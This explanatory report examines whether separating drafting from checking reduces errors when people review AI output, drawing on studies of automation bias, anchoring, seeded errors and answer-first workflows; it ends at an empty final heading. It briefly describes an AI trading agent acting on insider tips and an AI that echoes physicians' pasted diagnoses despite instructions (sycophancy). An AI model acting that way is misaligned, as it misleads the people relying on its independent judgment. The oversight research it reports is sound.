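# Separating drafting from checking when people use AI: does it reduce errors?

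## What separating drafting from checking means, and how to measure it

Separating drafting from checking means writing the first version of a text, plan or program in one step, then finding and correcting its errors in a separate step. Either a person or an AI system can write the draft. People who use AI assistants often combine the two steps. They ask for a draft, read it as it comes in, change what looks odd and send it on.

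Suppose a person asks an AI for a report on a market because they don't know it well, and 10 of the report's 200 factual claims are wrong. The wrong claims are written as confidently as the true ones. Would separating drafting from checking help this person find more of the 10 errors, and would it lead them to wrongly change or remove any of the 190 true claims?

### Why reading the draft straight through might fail

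One reason for doubt is automation bias, which *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. In an experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people working with an imperfect automated aid made errors of commission, where they followed the aid although it was wrong, and errors of omission, where they missed something because the aid had not pointed it out. In the market report, accepting an invented sales figure would be an error of commission, while failing to notice that the largest competitor is never mentioned would be an error of omission. A count of the 200 claims would not include the missing competitor.

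Anchoring is the tendency for people's later judgments to stay close to the first answer they see. Someone who has just read that a market grew by 12% will tend to find figures near 12% plausible, whether the number came from an AI or a person. People who work out an answer before looking at the AI's avoid anchoring on the AI's answer, but they may anchor on their own first guess instead.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) borrows the idea of a cognitive forcing function from medicine. This is a step built into a workflow that makes the user think before accepting an answer, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis. Several ways of separating drafting from checking are cognitive forcing functions, though they are called other things.

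### Ways to split the work

| Split by | What happens | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The person records an answer before seeing the AI's, then compares the two (an answer-first workflow) | The same person |
| Role | The person obtains a draft, then deliberately turns critic and looks for faults (role-switching) | The same person |
| Time | The person puts the draft away and reviews it later | The same person |
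| Checklist | The checker works through a list of likely errors | Usually the same person |
| Second person | Someone who had no part in the draft reviews it | Another person |
| Second AI session | An AI reviews the draft in a new conversation that holds none of the history of its making (fresh-session review) | An AI |
| Swapped jobs | The person writes and the AI looks for errors | An AI |

These combine freely: a colleague can use a checklist the next morning.

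Role-switching takes the least effort of these methods and is also the easiest to overrate. The person who prompted for the market report and now reads it as a critic has the same knowledge as before and has already seen the AI's answer. If they do not know that a figure is ten years old, reading more critically will not help them notice. A new checker may know, but their check is not necessarily independent, which means made without seeing or relying on the first judgment. For example, a colleague who receives the report with the note "I've been through this, it looks fine" has already seen the first person's verdict. Fresh-session review has a similar weakness. The new conversation lacks the old one's history, but if it uses the same model, any false figure the model learned in training is still there.

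### Where the idea comes from

The advice to create first and criticise later is usually traced to Alex Osborn, an advertising executive who began running "brainstorm sessions" at his agency in 1939. Challenger recounts in *The Man Who Taught Brains to Storm* that the first of Osborn's published rules held back all criticism of ideas "until the next day". Osborn saw the mind as part judicial and part creative. But he wanted more ideas, whereas a person with a market report wants fewer errors, so the long dispute over whether brainstorming groups produce more ideas does little to settle whether separating drafting from checking reduces errors.

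Software engineering has a closer precedent. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan (1976) of IBM described a formal inspection in which a team of about four people goes through a program's design or code piece by piece. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, runs the meeting. The designer and the coder take part but do not run it, whereas the owner of the material was in charge of the looser "walk-throughs" of the time. The team notes each error without looking for a solution, and the designer or coder makes the repairs afterwards. Fagan thus also separated finding errors from fixing them, arguing that a team works best with one objective at a time.

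### Counting what a check does

Two rates describe a check. The detection rate is the share of a draft's errors that the checker catches. A false correction is a correct item that the checker changes into a wrong one, and the rate of false corrections is the share of correct items that suffer this. Write *p* for the share of the draft's items that are wrong, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the rate of false corrections. The share of items still wrong after the check is then

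*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The left-hand term counts the errors that the checker missed, and the right-hand term the errors that the checker introduced.

In the market report *p* is 10 out of 200, or 5%. Suppose a cautious checker catches 4 of the 10 errors and spoils 2 of the 190 correct claims. Six old errors survive and two new ones join them, so 8 remain. Now suppose a more critical checker catches 6 and spoils 6. Four old errors survive, six new ones join them, and the report ends with 10, exactly as many as before anyone looked at it. (The catches are invented for the arithmetic; what people really catch is a matter for experiment.)

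A critical checker can add errors without being foolish, for example by changing a true but surprising growth figure to one they half remember. Because this draft has 19 correct claims for every wrong one, a check improves it only if *d* is more than 19 times *f*. In a worse draft, with 40 wrong claims out of 200, *d* need only be more than 4 times *f*. At the same two pairs of rates, the cautious checker would leave about 26 errors in that draft and the critical one about 21. Critical checking therefore works better when errors are common, but as AI drafts improve, the benefit of a check depends more on leaving correct claims alone.

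*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same identity, written in terms of right answers instead of wrong ones, for AI models that check their own work. The models it tested are long out of date, but the arithmetic still holds. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 24% of its wrong answers and made 3% of its right answers wrong. Because 93.6% of its answers had been right to begin with, its accuracy fell to 92.1%. The paper also tested two instructions on a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. Telling the model to look for faults, instead of simply asking the question again, raised the share of wrong answers it corrected from 45% to 48%, but also raised the share of right answers it made wrong from 8% to 22%. By the formula, the model, which started at 71% right, ends at 78% when asked again and at about 69% when told to look for faults.

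The formula assumes that every caught error is repaired properly. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) drops that assumption, again for models revising their own answers. It splits *d* into the share of wrong answers that trigger a revision and the share of those revisions that come out right. It splits *f* in the same way, into the share of right answers that trigger a revision and the share of those revisions that come out wrong. In the market report, a checker who spots six wrong claims but corrects only four has a *d* of 40%. To guard against bad fixes, Fagan required the team to inspect all the material again if repairs touched more than 5% of it.

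Chen and colleagues also found that automatic grading can overstate how many errors a second attempt fixes. A grading program marks an answer wrong if it cannot read it, so a second attempt that only restates the same answer legibly counts as a repair. In the tests where unreadable answers were common, this effect was larger than any real change in the answers.

### Seeded errors

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors the draft contained, including those nobody caught. Fagan, whose "error detection efficiency" is the same ratio, could count the missed errors when they were found later. In one program at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements and later testing found 8 more, while the acceptance test and six months of use revealed none. Inspections had therefore caught 38 of 46, or 82%. A market report seldom gets such a follow-up, and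 a wrong figure in it may never be discovered.

Researchers get around this by deliberately planting errors, called seeded errors, and measuring how many people detect. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) were designing a test in which job candidates check an AI's draft. They first instructed the AI to state a falsehood, but it refused in all five trials and sometimes explained why, which revealed the attempt to plant an error. Their software now inserts the errors after the model has replied. The errors are either statements that the source does not support or omissions of things it contains, both of which are common in machine-written summaries.

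Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All seven errors that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. By contrast, when Peh and colleagues gave a current model a faulty draft together with its source, it corrected every planted error in all 15 runs, on two tasks. Detection rates depend on the kind of error and the materials available as well as on the checker, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

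Litvak did not count false positives, so the 71 gives a value for *d* but not for *f*. It doesn't show how many sound passages an author would have rewritten on the best system's advice. Peh and colleagues warn that "a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion." Their test includes true but surprising statements alongside the planted errors, and to pass, a candidate must catch the errors and leave the true statements alone.

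A single report may also contain too few errors to distinguish a cautious checker from a critical one. A checker who catches half of all errors in the long run will catch four or fewer out of ten in more than a third of reports. Telling the two apart takes many seeded errors spread over many drafts.

### How overall accuracy hides a change in detection

A person who accepts all 200 claims unread gets a report that is 95% accurate, while one who catches six errors without spoiling any correct claims gets 98%. Checking can raise this draft's accuracy by at most five percentage points, and spoiling correct claims can cancel that gain.

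Overall accuracy can hide a drop in accuracy on the items that the AI gets wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and took the most common answer among three raters. In one arrangement, the raters first saw three candidate answers from an AI, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items the model itself got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. The researchers call these comparisons observational, so the AI's candidates may not account for the whole drop.

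In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, some of them with help from a simulated AI that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. People who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once were right 56% of the time overall, but only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong. For people who worked under a cognitive forcing function, the figures were 57% and 27%. Because the overall figures are so close, the second group must have done roughly five points worse than the first when the AI was right.

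Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people overseeing AI, offers a way to take such results apart. Imagine that every claim arouses some amount of suspicion in the checker, and that wrong claims on average arouse more. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages: how different right and wrong look to this checker. The threshold, or criterion, is the amount of suspicion at which the checker acts. With *z* standing for the function that turns a share into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 16% becomes about −1),

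sensitivity = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*)

threshold = −½[*z*(*d*) + *z*(*f*)]

For the cautious checker of the market report these come to 2.05 and 1.28, and for the critical one to 2.11 and 0.80. The two checkers can tell right from wrong about equally well. The critical checker caught two more errors almost entirely by acting on weaker suspicions, which also led it to spoil more correct claims. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that audit recommendations, points out that a judge's accuracy can change because the judge has become better at telling right from wrong or because it has become more suspicious. A designer would need to respond to these changes in opposite ways, but can't tell from a single accuracy score which one has happened.

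An AI's suggestion can change people's threshold without changing their sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others explored the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before saying a theme was present, while those who explored without one kept about the same threshold as people with no AI. Exploring took longer, at 48.5 seconds a puzzle compared with 28.9 for people who saw a recommendation alone. Knowing more about the subject made people better at telling real themes from false ones but had no effect on their threshold.

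## What people miss when they check AI work in the usual way

Separating drafting from checking is worth the extra effort only if it catches more errors, or makes fewer correct items wrong, than reading and judging the AI's answer in one sitting.

### Judging with the AI's answer in view

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments in July and August 2026, some from people working alone and some from people with AI help. The questions came from eight datasets, including one about whether an AI's message was deceptive and another about whether a household robot should refuse a task. The researchers chose questions that both people and AI models often get wrong, so AI errors were far more common than in the market report.

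They tested two kinds of help. In the first, raters chose among candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, shown in random order and without indicating which one the model favoured. In the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater, who could also edit the model's answers. The table compares the accuracy of three-person panels with and without help.

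| Kind of help | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points | 62.5% → 64.5% |

With the candidate answers, overall accuracy fell by 0.8 points because the loss and the gain nearly cancel. On the 34.7% of items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy fell by 16.1 points, which lowered the overall score by 5.6 points (0.347 × 16.1). On the other 65.3%, accuracy rose by 7.3 points, which raised the overall score by 4.8. The panels lost about 220 correct answers on the items Sonnet got wrong and gained about 190 on the items it got right.

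With the subtasks, overall accuracy rose by two points, even though the panels were right far less often when Gemini was wrong.

On the robot questions, people working alone correctly refused 89.7% of the detailed plans that were unsafe. They refused 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on the safe plans went up, so at least part of the change looks like a higher threshold for calling a plan unsafe.

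Offering several candidate answers was meant to help people notice when the model's top answer was wrong, but it rarely did. Among raters who picked from the list when the top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% chose the right one on the deception questions, and 16% did on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The subtasks were supposed to leave the uncertain parts to the person, but Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks on questions about cultural knowledge, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers.

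In one of the deception questions, an AI trading agent buys shares after insider tips and then tells its manager that it had considered the tips. The correct answer is that the message is not deceptive, because it discloses the tips. All three people who worked alone got this right. The three who saw Sonnet's candidates all called the message deceptive, as Sonnet did, although they were less confident than the first three.

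Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational because they ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. They also defined "wrong" by the answer the model gave on its own, which could differ from the advice a rater saw. This matters most on a set of factual questions where accuracy fell by 26.3 points with the candidate answers. The model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it was helping a rater, so some of its advice may have been worse. Finally, the raters were answering test questions rather than editing drafts they had asked for themselves.

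### Running checks that could not have found the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary work. In the study, 36 people who knew at least basic Python did six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made an automatic check fail in two, with a comment explaining the problem, and had a silent defect that the check missed in the other two. Participants had to pass the check before handing in their work, but the instructions warned them that it covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

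People readily noticed defects that made the check fail, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 (39%) that didn't. In 34 of the 43 cases where one of these silent defects remained, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the compulsory check. But in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its code. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge, even though the task mentioned cancellations. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

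In 40 cases participants did test something specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. In five of the 35, the participant did not see what the evidence meant, and in four the participant recognised the defect but failed to repair it. Participants fixed the defect in the other 26, and in two cases where they had not run a targeted test. Misread evidence and failed repairs explain only nine of the 43 failures. In the other 34, the participant never obtained evidence that could have exposed the defect.

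One participant did not ask what the tests left out, and explained afterwards that when the tests and the check both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Another noticed that the supplied example did not cover a requirement to ignore the difference between upper and lower case, tested that requirement and found that the code failed it.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. In the next three, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, and their confidence barely changed. They ran extra checks about as often as before (91% of cases, compared with 92%), but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Better-targeted checks seem to have mattered more than additional ones, although practice with the tasks could account for some of the improvement.

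A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is at most weak evidence that scrutiny fades quickly when errors are rare.

Knowledge of programming helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't show that another five minutes would have helped the others.

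The 39% is an average over six bugs. Participants fixed the easiest one 75% of the time and the hardest 8% of the time, so a different set of bugs could easily have given a much higher or lower figure.

### Wrong advice and trained physicians

People who have learned about AI's weaknesses still accept some of its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations with errors planted in three of the cases, and the other half received recommendations without errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants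 in both groups consulted the recommendations.

The physicians who received the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases where the advice was sound. If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference, the physicians' first choice was right in about 62% of those. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped even though it did not prevent the errors from lowering scores.

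Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this is the ordinary effect of giving people wrong information. The trial cannot rule that out, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the difference between its two groups combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

For someone who wants to know how many AI errors get past a reader, the objection changes little, since the errors got through in either case. It matters more for the choice of remedy. If people defer to AI in particular, then teaching them to trust it less might help. If any plausible wrong statement misleads them, they need something to compare it with, such as another source or an answer they worked out beforehand. (The same group's later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*,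 tests a prompt meant to make physicians more careful.)

Expertise in the subject seems to protect people only partly from bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so those cases alone would have given little sign of how much their accuracy differed when the suggestions were wrong.

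### What survives editing

People who edit a draft have more chances to correct errors than people who choose between answers, because they can rewrite any part of it, but they still miss many errors. Biro and colleagues studied physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to a summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

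Clinicians may catch obvious errors in AI drafts more often than subtle ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 AI-drafted replies at Stanford's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians had used 132 of them and discarded the rest. An AI checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft. The used drafts had fewer obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer, but slightly more of the subtler errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care.

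The overall difference suggests that clinicians filter out bad drafts. The finding about subtle errors is much weaker. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, and the largest increase for any one type was 1.1 percentage points, which is one or two errors at most. The AI checker was also unreliable, since a physician agreed with less than half of the specific errors it assigned. The study examined the drafts and not the messages clinicians finally sent, so it shows which drafts they chose to work from but not which errors they corrected.

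*For the record*, a review of AI systems that write clinical notes from recorded conversations, points out that finding an omission means recognising what is absent, which is another reason to expect omissions to survive checking. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that found one invention and six omissions. The invention was a record of procedures, including splinting, that nobody had carried out. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

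When the six physicians wrote notes on the same cases by hand, they also left out the item missing from the AI's draft 58% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing items weren't critical. But it also means that a physician who checks such a draft may overlook the same items the AI did.

The amount of editing is a poor measure of how many errors people catch. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-written notes and left 15% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 2% to 69%. Those who changed little may have received good drafts or skimmed bad ones, and some of the heavy editing may have been only for style.

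Review can also work well. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One possible reason is that speech recognition errors often make a sentence nonsensical, whereas a language model's errors usually read smoothly. A clinician can also compare the text with what they remember saying, unlike the person who asked for a report on a market they did not know.

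The quality of the draft affects how closely people look at it. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) studied audio description, the narration that describes a video's visuals for blind viewers. They asked 30 beginners to write descriptions from scratch and to edit two kinds of AI draft. One kind came from a bare instruction to describe the scene, and the other from a prompt that included professional guidelines and the video's context.

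The better drafts saved time and effort, and people deleted and rewrote more of the worse ones. But people often built on the draft's wording, and only 2 of 15 revised one subtle inaccuracy. Obvious faults prompted people to act, as the failed check did in the programming study, and a draft with fewer obvious faults gives them fewer reasons to look for subtle ones.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

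Older research has tested whether a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found that the combination did worse on average. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

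Drafting with AI is a creating task, but checking the draft means deciding whether each part is right. The better average for creating tasks is therefore weak evidence that people check well. Most of these experiments also predate the AI assistants people now use for drafting.

Later studies show that people lose accuracy by rejecting good answers as well as by accepting bad ones. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access must have overruled some of the model's correct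 answers or never obtained them, perhaps because they asked less complete questions.

Shi and colleagues measured how much accuracy could improve by combining people and AI. Working alone, their human panels were slightly less accurate than Sonnet but made different mistakes. The panels were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so someone who always knew which to believe would reach 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The panels corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. A good checker therefore need not be more accurate than the AI, as long as the checker makes different mistakes.

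It is hard to know when to believe the person over the AI. Shi and colleagues tried automatic rules, such as taking whichever answer came with more confidence. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rule for each scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Showing people the AI's answer first did not solve the problem either, because it left fewer cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong. Among the panels that saw Sonnet's candidates, such cases made up only about 7% of items.

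## Answering first, then seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer before forming their own often lose answers they would have got right alone. An answer-first workflow tries to prevent this. It has five steps:

1. The person reads the question and the material without looking at any AI answer.
2. They write down their own answer, so that they cannot drift towards the AI's without noticing.
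3. They look at the AI's answer.
4. They list the places where the two differ.
5. They settle each difference, preferably by going back to a source, and record a final answer.

Before reading an AI's market report, a person could list the competitors they expect to see and guess the size of the market. If the report leaves out one of those competitors, they can spot the omission by comparing the report with their list. A reader who only checked the report's claims one by one would easily miss it. The AI's figures also cannot anchor a guess the person has already written down.

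The arithmetic shows what the method depends on. Let *a* be the share of the AI's errors for which the person's own answer is right, and *k* the share of those right answers that the person keeps after seeing the AI's. Leaving aside errors that come to light only during the comparison, the detection rate is

*d* = *a* × *k*

Now let *b* be the share of the AI's correct answers for which the person's own answer is wrong, and *m* the share of those wrong answers that the person keeps. The rate of false corrections is

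*f* = *b* × *m*

The person's knowledge limits *a*. Answering first is supposed to raise *k*, but people who anchor on their first guess may keep their wrong answers too, which raises *m*. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes that accountants record their own estimate before seeing a model's, and acknowledges this risk.

### Three forcing functions

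Buçinca and colleagues used photographs of meals to compare three cognitive forcing functions. In the first, people chose an ingredient, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their choice. In the second, the suggestion stayed hidden until they clicked a button. In the third, it appeared after a forced 30-second pause. Only the first is an answer-first workflow. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

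When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised people's accuracy from 8% to 27%, but people without AI got 49% of the same questions right. Forcing functions therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Even with them, people accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% when they saw the AI's answer immediately. Across all questions, people without AI were the least accurate, at 42%, because they also missed the AI's good advice.

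The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a pause or a button. It also doesn't show that people strongly disliked the designs that worked. On a five-point scale, average willingness to use the system often was 3.62 with forcing functions and 3.78 without, not a significant difference, though people found the forcing functions more complex. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted their design more did worse when the AI was wrong, but people who trust an AI will accept more of its errors under any design.

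When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the rate of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the other participants, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. A fully correct answer was much harder to give because participants also had to choose a low-carbohydrate replacement for the ingredient.

### Experts who rarely changed their minds

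Online workers have little experience judging carbohydrates, but *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested specialists. In that study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's results. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it earlier.

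The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Findings just below and just above that threshold should look much alike on the X-ray, so comparing how often radiologists reported them is a test of anchoring. Radiologists who saw the AI's results at once reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered first reported 25% of the findings just below and 40% of those just above. The flag seems to have influenced radiologists more when they saw it from the start.

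To compare accuracy when the AI was right and wrong, Fogliato and colleagues used the findings on which they expected radiologists to agree most.

| | AI shown at once | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

The 4-point gain when the AI was wrong could easily be chance in so small a study. But if all four figures are accurate, answering first raises accuracy by 4 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 2 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, and at that rate answering first would lower overall accuracy by about 1.6 points.

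The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's results, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. In the terms used above, *k* and *m* were both close to 1. The AI was more accurate than these radiologists were. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who had seen the AI's results at once.

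Answering first did not take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who answered first found the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others. The order made almost no difference on findings that needed immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those closely either way.

### Lay people who changed their minds too easily

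Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 lay people to judge whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases. In half the conditions, people decided on their own, then saw the AI's suggestion and decided again. In the other half, they decided with the suggestion in view and then reconsidered with it hidden. Everyone made two decisions, so extra effort could not explain any difference. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first.

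The work appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu adds that physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation before deciding.

Recording an answer first did not always protect lay people from bad advice, however. When the AI was wrong and a language model explained its verdict, their accuracy was 21 points lower with the AI than without it. Xu and colleagues treat the round without AI as the first, so many of these people had apparently written down the right answer and then given it up. Their *k* was too low, whereas the radiologists' *m* was too high. The reason Xu offers in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* is that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts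 may use it to form their opinion.

### A trial in which the AI went first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders, answering before and after seeing the AI's answer, with 70 US physicians. In an hour-long session, each physician worked through up to six written cases based on real patients, listing possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis and the next steps. A version of GPT-4 with special instructions analysed each case, compared its analysis with the physician's, and criticised each diagnosis.

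In one arm, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered with ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The score without AI comes from the initial answers of the 43 physicians who answered first. Their gain of about 7 points is the difference between their scores before and after they saw the AI's answer, so part of it could come from having a second look at the case.

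The 3-point difference between the two orders is not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of the physician going first to 7.6 points in favour of the AI going first. Everett and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect a 10-point difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which they call clinically actionable decisions, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). This was a secondary outcome, and the researchers describe the whole trial as exploratory.

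Physicians who answered first still gained a good deal from the AI. After they saw its analysis, their scores on the actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### When the AI anchors on the person

The trial also found anchoring in the other direction: the physicians' answers influenced the AI's. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the conversation along with the case. The system's instructions told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering what the physician had written, but a language model generates its reply from everything in the conversation, including text it has been told to ignore.

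Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each arm and checked how often the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had received those diagnoses. When it had not, the researchers compared its analysis with diagnoses by physicians in the other arm, and all three matched in only 3% of cases. Overlap on next steps was also higher in the first group, at 52% compared with 24%. The sample covered only two of the six patients, and newer models may behave differently, but the gap in diagnoses is too large to be due to chance.

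Anchoring of this kind undermines the comparison that the method depends on. If a physician's first diagnosis is wrong and the AI repeats it, the physician sees two matching answers and becomes more confident, even though the second is partly a copy of the first. Everett and colleagues connect the anchoring to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

A simple precaution is to keep one's own answer out of the prompt. The person can write it on paper, give the AI only the question and the material, and compare the two answers afterwards. If they want the AI to criticise their answer, they can paste it in after the AI has given its own.

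This also complicates the comparison between the two orders. The physicians who answered first worked with a less independent AI, so the trial does not show how they would have done with one that had never seen their answers. The groups also differed in their access to the AI's summary of agreements and disagreements. It was optional for physicians who saw the AI first, while for those who answered first it was supposed to appear automatically but was missing in 10% of cases.

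### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The most awkward result for answering first comes from a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

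Forming their own view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve physicians' performance, even in the final block, when the AI was always wrong and answering first ought to help most. In that block, the physicians who formed their own view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

Neely gives no confidence interval for this difference, and with 48 people split between two groups, it could be due to chance. The trial also tested a single skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training.

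### Why the results conflict

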